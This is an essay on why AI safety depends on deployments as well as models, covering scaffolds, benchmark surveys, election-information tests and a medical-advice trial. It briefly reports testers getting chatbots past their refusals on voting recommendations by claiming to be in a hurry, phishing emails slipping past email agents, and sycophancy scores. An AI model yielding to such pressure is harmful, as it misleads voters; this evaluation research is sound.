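# Safety properties of AI deployments that testing the model alone cannot measure

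## Models, deployments and what a safety test observes

The safety of an AI product depends partly on its trained model and partly on the software around the model, the users, the colleagues who check the users' work, and the managers who hear about mistakes. Most published safety tests examine only the model, so they leave out safety properties that can differ between two deployments of the same model.

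Suppose two hospitals give their doctors the same AI assistant. At each, a doctor asks how often to give methotrexate to a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. The right answer is once a week, and a daily dose can kill. The assistant tells both doctors "daily", and both copy the answer into the prescription. At one hospital, a pharmacist reads every prescription before the drug leaves the pharmacy, notices the error and phones the ward. At the other, night-time prescriptions go straight to an automatic dispensing cabinet, and nobody notices the error until the patient is ill.

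The *model* is the trained network that produced the answer, with its weights fixed and without any surrounding software. The *scaffold* is the software around it: the supplier's standing instructions, the drug database that the assistant searches, its memory of earlier conversations, the screen the doctor types into, and any tools. A *deployment* is a model with its scaffold, used by particular people in a particular organisation for particular tasks. The two hospitals therefore have the same model but separate deployments. If a hospital let the model enter prescriptions itself, working through the ordering software over many steps, the model would be acting as an *agent*.

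Both deployments had the same *failure*, which here was a wrong output but for an agent could also be a wrong action. Only one deployment had *harm*, meaning damage to someone. That difference did not come from the model. The chance that somebody stops a wrong dose is a *deployment-level property*, a safety property that can differ between two deployments of the same model.

An evaluator could measure that chance before any patient falls ill. She writes thirty prescriptions with known errors for invented patients, adds them to a few weeks of normal work, and counts how many are stopped. A *planted-case test* like this puts cases with a known right answer into ordinary work to see whether people or systems catch them. She needs a reliable way to withdraw each prescription before a drug reaches a real person. She should also plant some prescriptions that look odd but are correct, because otherwise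 a pharmacist who blocked everything would get a perfect score.

The result estimates how often the pharmacy catches wrong doses, which testing the model alone cannot measure. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model gets a dose wrong in one answer out of 200 and doctors copy whatever they read. If the pharmacy stops 90% of wrong doses, one answer in 2,000 leads to a patient receiving a wrong dose, compared with one in 200 if there is no check. Thirty cases is a small sample, though. A pharmacy that misses one error in ten would still catch all thirty about 4% of the time. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the model makes, since a hundredfold overdose is easier to spot than a plausible dose at the wrong interval.

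### What an ordinary evaluation records

An ordinary model evaluation would find the methotrexate error but would not test the hospital's pharmacy. Such evaluations usually use a benchmark, which *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a dataset of prompts or tasks together with a metric for scoring the model. For drug advice, an evaluator might collect several hundred dosing questions with reference answers, send each one to the model, have a person or a second model mark the replies, and report the percentage correct. No doctor reads the replies and no ordering software acts on them, which makes the method cheap and easy to repeat and allows a fair comparison between models. A developer who finds the methotrexate error this way can fix it for both hospitals at once.

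*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) classified 210 safety benchmarks by hand. Of these, 89% used fixed data, 68% tested isolated single exchanges with the model, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on a pass/fail proportion. The paper presents the exact counts as indicative. The figure for single exchanges matters because several widely reported cases of harm from AI developed over many interactions rather than from any single response, according to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026).

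A benchmark score also holds only for the inputs in the benchmark. It gives the rate of failure once a certain kind of request has arrived, and leaves open how often such requests arrive. Yu and colleagues work through an example with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which on one safety benchmark refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. They multiply the share of requests that the model did not refuse by how common each kind is in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations:

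calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

Self-harm requests make up 0.05% of queries there and hateful ones 0.14%. At the model's refusal rates, roughly one query in 90,000 is an unrefused self-harm request and one in 15,000 is an unrefused hateful request. Unrefused hateful requests are therefore about six times as common, although the two refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points. A school's chatbot and a bank's would each receive a different mix of queries, even with the model's refusal rates unchanged.

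Li and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, and those in industry described using internal evaluations instead of published benchmarks. These evaluations draw on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Five people recruited through professional networks and social media are not enough to establish how common this is, but the account is plausible. If it is right, outsiders can see little of this testing, because companies rarely share their internal tests.

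*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) notes that organizations adopting AI systems commonly rely on the results in a developer's documentation and do not run their own evaluations. The paper surveys 186 reports issued with model releases and 248 later sources. It deliberately excludes effects on people and society that depend on deployment, because evaluating them requires knowledge of the application that the developer of a general model often lacks. A hospital choosing an AI assistant has that knowledge but may well have no staff to run the evaluations.

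### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers met this problem decades before language models. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told MIT News that aerospace engineers created the discipline of system safety in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles. AI researchers tend to borrow her version of the theory.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2016) distinguishes reliability from safety, which engineers often treat as the same property. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification over a stated time and under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned losses that people find unacceptable. An engineer can establish a valve's reliability on a test bench, but can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing which plant it is in and what it connects to. Leveson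 therefore calls safety an emergent property, because it comes from the way the parts fit together and can't be found by inspecting them one at a time.

Leveson's example of reliable parts in an unsafe whole is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft launched in January 1999. Each of its three legs carried a sensor to detect touchdown. The software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software appears to have stored the false signal as a landing. When it began to use the sensor data, at a height of 40 metres, it shut down the engines, and the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second. The cause of the loss is not known for certain, but *The Role of Software in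 Spacecraft Accidents* gives this sequence as the most likely one. If it is right, the legs behaved normally and the software met its written requirements, so each would have passed its own test.

Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". By her definition a part fails only when it misses its specification, so nothing on the lander failed, yet its reliable parts did not make it safe. The hospital example shows that a system can be safe even when one of its parts is unreliable. The model was plainly wrong, but the hospital with the pharmacist was still safe, at least on the night in question. Leveson's own example of an unreliable but safe part is a plant operator who ignores a prescribed procedure that would have caused an accident in the circumstances.

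The comparison with a valve is imperfect because a valve has a specification, while nobody has written a complete one for a general-purpose language model. In practice, a model's "reliability" therefore means its score on whichever prompts the evaluator chose. A good score is weaker evidence of a safe deployment for a model than for a valve, and some researchers conclude that tests of a model alone can never settle whether a deployment is safe.

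### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) applies Leveson's approach to generative AI. It sorts evaluations into three layers by what they examine.

The *capability* layer covers the technical parts in isolation: the model's outputs, its training data, and its input and output filters. The *human interaction* layer covers people using the system, including whether it works at the point of use, which groups it serves badly, and whether people come to trust it too much. The *systemic impact* layer covers the larger structures around the system, such as labour markets, public institutions and the natural environment.

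The paper's running example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether readers believe them depends on who the readers are and how the product presents the statements (a clear label on synthetic content may help), so measuring belief requires a study with people. Whether public trust in shared media then declines also depends on factors such as the presence of fact-checking institutions, which studies of individual readers can't capture. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and the boundaries between the layers are gradual. For example, an attempt to break a model's safeguards is usually a capability test, but it measures human interaction if the evaluator records how difficult the attacker found it.

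*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a workplace study that shows what the outer layers can add. Measures of what the AI could do in principle might have led an organisation to assume that employees would save time, but researchers who observed the employees found extra work and hidden friction.

The layers are useful for showing what evaluators had neglected, but they are coarse for judging a single deployment. The pharmacist's check is neither a capability nor quite an interaction with the AI, since the pharmacist may never see the assistant. Weidinger and colleagues do include small local systems, such as care in a clinic, under systemic impact, but this puts one hospital's pharmacy in the same layer as the national labour market. The layers also have no obvious place for what an agent's tools allow it to do. The meaning of "AI system" varies between papers too. Weidinger and colleagues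 use it for a model, perhaps with further training and filters, that is ready to go into a product, while Reuel and colleagues use it for a model already situated in an application, so a "system-level" finding in one paper can be a model-level finding in another.

The DeepMind group gathered every safety evaluation applied to a generative AI system that its members and reviewers knew of, up to 10 October 2023. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% of these evaluations belonged to the capability layer, 9.1% to human interaction and 5.3% to systemic impact. Because the collection relied on what its compilers knew, it could easily lean towards their own field. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* by systematically searching English-language work up to 15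 December 2023. Among more than 200 evaluations, they again found few that studied people or wider effects, though such studies were more common for some risks, including economic and environmental harm and the loss of human autonomy.

Those figures are now three years old, and later surveys classify their material differently. Yu and colleagues did not divide the 210 benchmarks they reviewed by layer; the nearest figure is the 68% that use isolated single exchanges. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) covers 791 measures of AI ethics, of which 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction between user and output, with many measures in more than one category. The increase from 9.1% to 25.4% is not evidence of progress, because the two collections differ in scope. The newer one includes measures of trust, nearly all of which inherently concern the user, and it covers ethics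 broadly, while the older one covered safety evaluations of generative AI. The surveys do agree that evaluators have many ways to score a model's output and far fewer to find out what happens to that output afterwards.

Deployment-level properties that need tests of their own include these:

- performance with users: how well people do a task with the system, which may be better or worse than the model's own score;
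- over-reliance: people accepting wrong output when they could have done better by rejecting it;
- tool permissions: what each tool lets an agent do, with limits that hold whatever the model decides;
- the behaviour of many agents acting at once;
- escalation paths: the steps by which a warning sign reaches someone with the authority to act on it.

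## Does safety belong to the model or to the deployment?

Even complete knowledge of a model would not be enough to determine a property of its deployment. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), computer scientists at the University of Oxford, base a general argument on this point in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write about alignment, roughly whether an AI system does what the people relying on it want, but the argument applies equally to safety.

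### The argument and its premises

One example is a pair of medical deployments that use the same model. Deployment A passes a user's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first response. Deployment B adds an instruction to ask first about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies. A answers the question as the user put it, while B makes no recommendation until the user has supplied the missing facts. Both deployments use identical weights, so no test of the weights alone can detect this difference.

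The general form is

B = f(M, S, C)

where B is the behaviour of the deployed system, M is the model, S is the scaffold and C is the context, meaning the users, the task and the arrangements for oversight. The argument has three premises:

1. Deployed behaviour depends on the scaffold and the context as well as on the model.
2. A test of the model alone leaves the scaffold and the context open.
3. In real use the scaffold and the context vary, and the variation matters.

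If all three hold, a test of the model cannot determine B, and more data of the same kind would not help. For example, asking another thousand dosing questions would not show whether anyone reads the prescriptions. Statisticians would say that B is not identifiable from such a test.

Safety depends on context in two ways. Before the model answers, users decide which questions to ask and how to word them. Afterwards, people decide what to do with the answer. Training can help a model cope with a badly worded question, but it cannot put a pharmacist on the night shift to check the answer. The Oxford example varies only the scaffold, so it supports only part of the equation. The two hospitals with the same methotrexate error provide the missing case.

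A benchmark has to fix a scaffold and a context, because testing a model requires giving it input in some format and marking its output somehow. The values it fixes are usually ones that few deployments share. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how much these choices can matter by giving five models the same items as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. On the items that tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion, the models resisted that opinion 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. GPT-5.2 scored highest in the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one. Some of the gap may come from the marking, since a program marked the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones. Either way, the models' sycophancy scores depended on the test setup even before anyone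 deployed them.

Whether a result carries over from the benchmark's settings to a deployment's is an empirical question, and the answer varies. A single pair of deployments that behave differently is enough to show that M does not determine B, but this leaves open how large the difference is.

A test can also limit B without fixing it. A developer can look for the worst case by removing the scaffold's protective parts and seeing what the model can do. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to run a political influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. A low score on such a test is evidence about many deployments at once, although a better scaffold than the tester's might still raise the score.

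At the hospital with the pharmacist, the deployment was safer than the model's answer, so the model's error rate did not limit the hospital's safety. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore seem mistaken in treating evidence about a model as an upper bound on what anyone can claim for a deployment. The equation also limits what people can conclude from testing only deployments. Even a thorough study of the scaffold and the context does not determine M, so a hospital that switches models cannot assume that last year's results still apply.

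### The benchmark audit and the scaffold test

Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders read the documentation of 16 benchmarks and score each one on eight aspects of interaction, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). All 16 scored 0 on verification support, which is whether the output helps the user check it, for instance by stating uncertainty or citing a source. Fifteen scored 0 on the user's control over how the model reaches its answer. The other, τ-bench, scored 1. It tests agents that use tools and talk to users under a set of policies. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores.

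WildBench scored 0 on six of the eight aspects, even though its tasks come from a collection of more than a million real chatbot conversations. It grades a single response against a checklist.

Vishwarupe and colleagues chose the benchmarks for their relevance to the argument and drew part of the scoring scheme from their own earlier research. In borderline disagreements they used the lower score, which favours their thesis that benchmarks neglect interaction, although they call the rule conservative. Because of this rule, HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, received one of the 16 zeros for verification support, even though one coder had given it a 1 for its measures of explanation. Changing that score would barely alter the pattern. A larger limitation is that the audit records what testers have not measured, not what a model test could never measure. Vishwarupe and colleagues themselves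 suggest adding a verification score to MT-Bench, a benchmark of short conversations.

Their scaffold test bears more directly on the argument. It gave 15 medical, legal and technical requests to each of three models under four different system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. One prompt was plain. The others told the model to clarify the request, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Two raters scored the resulting 180 transcripts without knowing which prompt had produced them. Twelve of the 15 requests left out details that the model needed, and on those the mean scores for verification support were:

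| Model | Plain prompt | Verification prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The verification prompt raised Claude's scores to the maximum on all twelve requests and left GPT-4o's average unchanged. Llama's score fell, though its variation across the four prompts could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Llama scored highest with the plain prompt and Claude scored highest with the verification prompt, so in these results the best model depends on the scaffold.

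The test had only twelve transcripts per cell, and the raters rescored every transcript after discussing their early disagreements. The flat result for GPT-4o, a much older model than Claude Opus 4.7, seems inconsistent with an example in the same paper, where GPT-4o gives an answer labeled 2 under the verification prompt. The example is not from the blinded test, but it suggests that GPT-4o might respond to the prompt on other requests. The main limitation is that the test had no users. It varied the scaffold but not the context, and it did not check whether a response that scored 2 would help anyone catch an error.

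Gringras ran a much larger experiment, with 60,112 scored responses from six models on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises a draft, and the first copy may revise it. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate model call that doesn't see the whole question, and then combines the answers. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the overall rate of safe responses by 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

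Those averages show little effect for two of the three scaffold designs, but they hide large effects in opposite directions. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. Across all four benchmarks, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 70.2% and Llama 67.0% when both answered directly, but under map-reduce Llama led by about 68% to 55%. Claude Opus 4.6, however, ranked first among the five models with results on every benchmark, both when answering directly and under map-reduce.

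Part of the map-reduce effect is an artefact of the test. Splitting a multiple-choice question usually left the parts without the answer options. When Gringras put the options back, on a sample of bias and truthfulness items, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama recovered nothing. A company whose users ask open questions might therefore see a smaller change, but it would be unwise to assume so without testing.

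Testing every combination would be expensive, since ten models, ten scaffolds and ten contexts already make a thousand. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that evaluators need comparable results and propose testing all models under the same few scaffolds. Their own data show a difficulty with this, because a standard verification prompt would favour Claude, while GPT-4o might have done better with different wording.

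Tests of agents that handle email produced similar results. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) ran 220,000 evaluations with 11 models and 10 kinds of system prompt. The combination of prompt and model strongly affected how many phishing emails got past the agent.

### Misuse and what the model cannot see

Phishing is also the main example in a better-known argument, which concerns models that write such emails. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, points out that a phishing email is an ordinary email. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as colleagues do every day. The harm is in the attachment or the linked page, which the model never sees.

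A model can respond only to its input. If a criminal and an office manager send it the same request, it has no basis for helping one and refusing the other. Suppose one such request in 1,000 comes from a criminal. Refusing them all would turn away 999 honest users for each criminal, while refusing none would help every criminal. More safety training cannot improve on this, because the requests are identical. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where the missing information is available. Email scanners can inspect attachments, and a company that hosts a model can review hundreds of queries from one account.

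In this argument, the model lacks information about the deployment when it has to answer, and an attacker has a strong reason to withhold it. The Oxford argument was about an evaluator who lacked that information but could in principle collect it.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and it allows exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse requests for them without knowing the context. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also make an exception for people's over-reliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they say studying models makes sense.

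Agents weaken the argument somewhat. A model that runs a whole influence campaign has to plan it, write the messages and adapt them, so the purpose is much harder to hide. Anthropic found that its latest models, with training and safeguards in place, refused nearly every task in the campaign test. An attacker can still break the work into innocent-looking requests, perhaps sent to different models, and then the phishing argument applies again.

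Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with a post called *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that intervening directly on the model can sometimes make AI safer, while other interventions belong in the surrounding system or the deployment. He thinks a blanket rule for or against either approach is unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because they mean different things by a "model property". Narayanan and Kapoor ask where to find the information needed to judge safety, while O'Keefe asks where a change would improve it. Training a model to refuse requests for abuse images makes many deployments safer at once, even though fully judging any one deployment's safety would also require looking at its filters and users. The remaining dispute is over how many serious risks are like abuse images and how many are like phishing,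 which has to be worked out risk by risk.

### Three ways to depend on a deployment

It is easier to decide whether safety belongs to the model or to the deployment if we split safety into specific properties and ask what an evaluator would need to measure each one.

A safety property is *deployment-only* if it is undefined for the model alone and can be measured only in an organisation that uses the model. One example is the time it takes to escalate a warning, such as the hours between a nurse noticing a wrong dose and someone with authority switching the assistant off.

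Over-reliance is a *joint* property because it requires both a model that gives wrong answers and people who might accept them. The model influences how many errors people accept, for example through how confident its wording is, but doesn't determine it, because a pharmacist and an exhausted junior doctor may accept different shares of the same errors. An evaluator can measure over-reliance without a live deployment by recruiting people similar to the intended users and showing them the model's answers on a realistic screen, though the result might not carry over to a busy ward.

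Refusals are *modified dispositions*. A model refuses some share of a given set of prompts before anyone builds a product around it, and the deployment then raises or lowers that share. Users can change it too. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), testers asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the story, reports that all five declined at first, but that saying the user was in a hurry got around most of the refusals. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the testers' invented liberal and conservative voters. A test of single exchanges would have missed this because it would have recorded only the five initial refusals.

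| Kind of property | Example | What an evaluator needs | What a test of the model alone provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment-only | Time to escalate a warning | The organisation | Nothing |
| Joint | Over-reliance | The model, and people like its users | One influence on the result |
| Modified disposition | Refusals | The model and a set of prompts | A starting value |

All three kinds are deployment-level properties, but the stronger claim that a property "exists only at deployment" is true only of the deployment-only kind. Over-reliance exists wherever people use the model, including in a laboratory, and a tendency to refuse exists as soon as training ends. The three kinds do not correspond to the DeepMind group's three layers, which do not depend on whether the model determines the answer.

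### When the safer model changes with the deployment

Joint properties can make it impossible to say which of two models is safer. In an invented example, model A gives a link to a source with every dose, and model B gives the dose alone. Pharmacists have time to follow the links, so they catch most of A's errors. Staff on a busy telephone helpline don't follow them, and the link makes a wrong dose look well founded. The same staff are more likely to ask a nurse when B gives them only a number. The table shows the error-acceptance rate, which is the share of a model's wrong answers that people accept.

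| | Hospital pharmacy | Telephone helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (with links) | 10% | 60% |
| Model B (no links) | 25% | 40% |

On this measure, A is safer in the pharmacy and B is safer on the helpline, so no single ranking of the models is correct for both deployments.

Averaging the two columns would rank the models, but the order depends on the weights. If a share *w* of all wrong answers goes to pharmacies and the rest to helplines, A's average acceptance rate is 60 − 50*w* per cent and B's is 40 − 15*w* per cent. A has the lower rate only if *w* is above 4/7, or about 57%, so the ranking depends as much on who the customers are as on how the models behave.

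The number of wrong answers that get through also depends on how often each model is wrong. Multiplying a model's error rate by its acceptance rate gives the share of all its answers that are wrong and get through. In the pharmacy, A lets fewer errors through if it makes less than 2.5 times as many as B. On the helpline, it has to make less than two-thirds as many. A is safer in both places if it meets the stricter helpline condition, and B is safer in both if A makes more than 2.5 times as many errors. The choice depends on the deployment only between those limits. An ordinary benchmark can therefore show which model is safer when one is far more accurate, but probably not when two leading models have similar scores.

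### The 2026 test of chatbots' answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had the firm Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's were wrong.

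Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. In the equation's terms, Anthropic was saying that the test had the right M but the wrong S. The nonprofit said it had separately checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found them comparable.

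The objection is reasonable in principle. Anthropic said in April that it trains Claude to treat political views even-handedly, but that other measures belong to the Claude.ai website, including standing instructions about neutrality and a banner directing people to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. Web search, when a user has it enabled, can find information newer than the model's training data. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used search for 92% and 95% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms. Without search, either model would presumably give outdated registration deadlines more often.

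The nonprofit's comparison counts against the objection in this case. If the answers were comparable, the extra scaffold made little difference to their accuracy, and testing through the API gave a fair estimate for the website. But the strength of this evidence depends on the size of the comparison, which is hard for outsiders to judge because it was internal. If it used fifty questions on each interface, a fall in the error rate from one in three to one in five could easily go unnoticed.

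Comparable answers could also affect voters differently depending on the deployment. The TurboVote banner appears beside the answer and does not change its text. A voter on Claude.ai might read the wrong deadline, follow the banner and find the right one, while a voter using an app built on the API would see only the wrong deadline. Comparing the two sets of answers addressed the accuracy of the text, which is a modified disposition, but it cannot measure the share of voters who end up misinformed, which is a joint property.

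Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on 600 prompts about its election policy, half of them harmful and half legitimate. The models responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. These scores measure whether a model refuses the right requests, so a model could score this well and still often get deadlines wrong.

A similar argument took place in 2024. For Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, election officials and other experts rated 130 answers from five models, all collected through APIs. Most of the raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use its Meta AI product, not the Llama 2 model for developers. Meta said that when it put the same questions to Meta AI, most responses directed users to resources for finding information from state election authorities. Anthropic said that its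 election pop-up would not appear through the API. The testers replied that developers build apps on these APIs, so voters may use the models without knowing it. Narayanan and Kapoor cited this investigation as a case where studying models makes sense.

Both replies are partly right, because they concern different deployments. An API test without safeguards is a good guide to an app whose developer added none, but a poor guide to Meta AI. A better study would ask Claude the same questions through the bare API, through the API with search, and on the website, then ask people who had read the answers when they have to register. Grading Claude's answers would show how the scaffold affects accuracy, and grading the readers' answers would show whether the banner helps.

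The distinction also affects who benefits from a fix. After NPR's test of voting recommendations, Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to such requests. That change protects visitors to the website, but people using other companies' apps benefit only if those companies write similar instructions or Anthropic trains the change into the model.

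## How well people do with the system

*Joint performance* is the result people reach when they use an AI system for a task. One way to measure it is to ask voters for their registration deadline after they have read a chatbot's answer. Joint performance can be better or worse than what the same people would manage without the system, and better or worse than the system's own answer. It matters in medicine because many people now consult a chatbot before they see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

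### Why an evaluator needs three measurements

To interpret joint performance, an evaluator also needs to know how people do without the system and how the system does without people, on the same tasks. Two subtractions then give the useful quantities:

benefit to users = joint performance − people alone

loss in use = system alone − joint performance

Suppose, with invented figures, that a symptom chatbot recommends the right care in 90% of cases when it receives a full description, and that its users choose the right care in 60%. The chatbot helps them if they would have chosen correctly in 40% of cases without it, but makes them worse off if they would have done so in 70%, so the first two figures aren't enough to tell whether it helps. Without the chatbot's own score, the developer can't tell whether to improve the model's medical knowledge or the way it talks to people.

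Measuring how people do with the system is expensive, so it would be useful to predict joint performance from how people and the model each do alone. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested this with 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark. The study collected answers from people alone, two models alone, and people chatting with one of the models. A formula combining the two solo scores correlated at only 0.55 to 0.63 with joint performance on individual questions, leaving at least 60% of the variation unexplained.

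The difference between the models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b when each answered alone. Its lead fell to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. A company choosing between the two models on benchmark scores would expect a far larger improvement than its users would get.

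Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user typing the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which users got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of them. Most of these users had started by asking something other than the original question, often leaving out information needed to solve it. GPT-4o also classified the conversations, so these percentages are approximate.

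The chatbots still helped more often than they hurt. People who tried a question first corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Some users found the right answer when the model never gave it, especially with the weaker model.

### The medical-advice trial

A user with an exam question can copy in the complete text, but a user with a headache has to decide what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of that situation with 1,298 adults in the UK.

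Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who had not seen the agreed answers, listed the medical conditions that could explain each scenario. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice.

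The trial had four arms. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per arm.

When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who used their usual sources instead, did better. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%.

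Choosing the right level of care matters more for safety than naming the condition, since it determines whether a sick person reaches a hospital. The models alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. People in all four arms tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. Accuracy was therefore at least 60 percentage points lower for naming a condition when people used the models, but about 12 points lower for choosing the right care.

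The larger figure may be somewhat inflated. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions had more chances to match. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone could easily name more. The comparison of care levels avoids this problem because each answer had to be one of five options.

### Where the right answers went missing

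Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, so the loss can be traced in two steps. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval for the average number of relevant conditions in a participant's final answer.

| Arm | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model names one in conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
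| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Accuracy first fell when participants described the scenarios to the models themselves. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of these conversations, compared with 95% of cases when they were given the full scenario. In 16 of a sample of 30 conversations, the user began with only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the user never added any more symptoms. A participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Two others described the same terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

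A doctor would ask about details a patient leaves out, such as when the symptoms began. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks miss this stage because they start from cases already put into words.

The second loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. Users kept a relevant suggestion only about half the time, even assuming that every correct final answer came from the chatbot. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

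Of the three models, Command R+ scored lowest at naming relevant conditions when tested alone and highest in conversation, though the margins of error in conversation overlap. Yet its users gave the fewest relevant conditions. Participants did not know which model they had, so its reputation can't explain this. A developer who looked only at the transcripts would have picked Command R+ as the best of the three for naming conditions.

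The participants were acting out a scenario, without the pain or fear that might make a real patient more careful or less coherent. Unlike real patients, they also read a description of their symptoms before they talked to the chatbot.

### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. They say newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether users would benefit. More medical knowledge could have raised the models' own score of 94.9% only slightly. To improve the users' result, a newer model would have to ask better questions and make its main conclusion easier to recognise.

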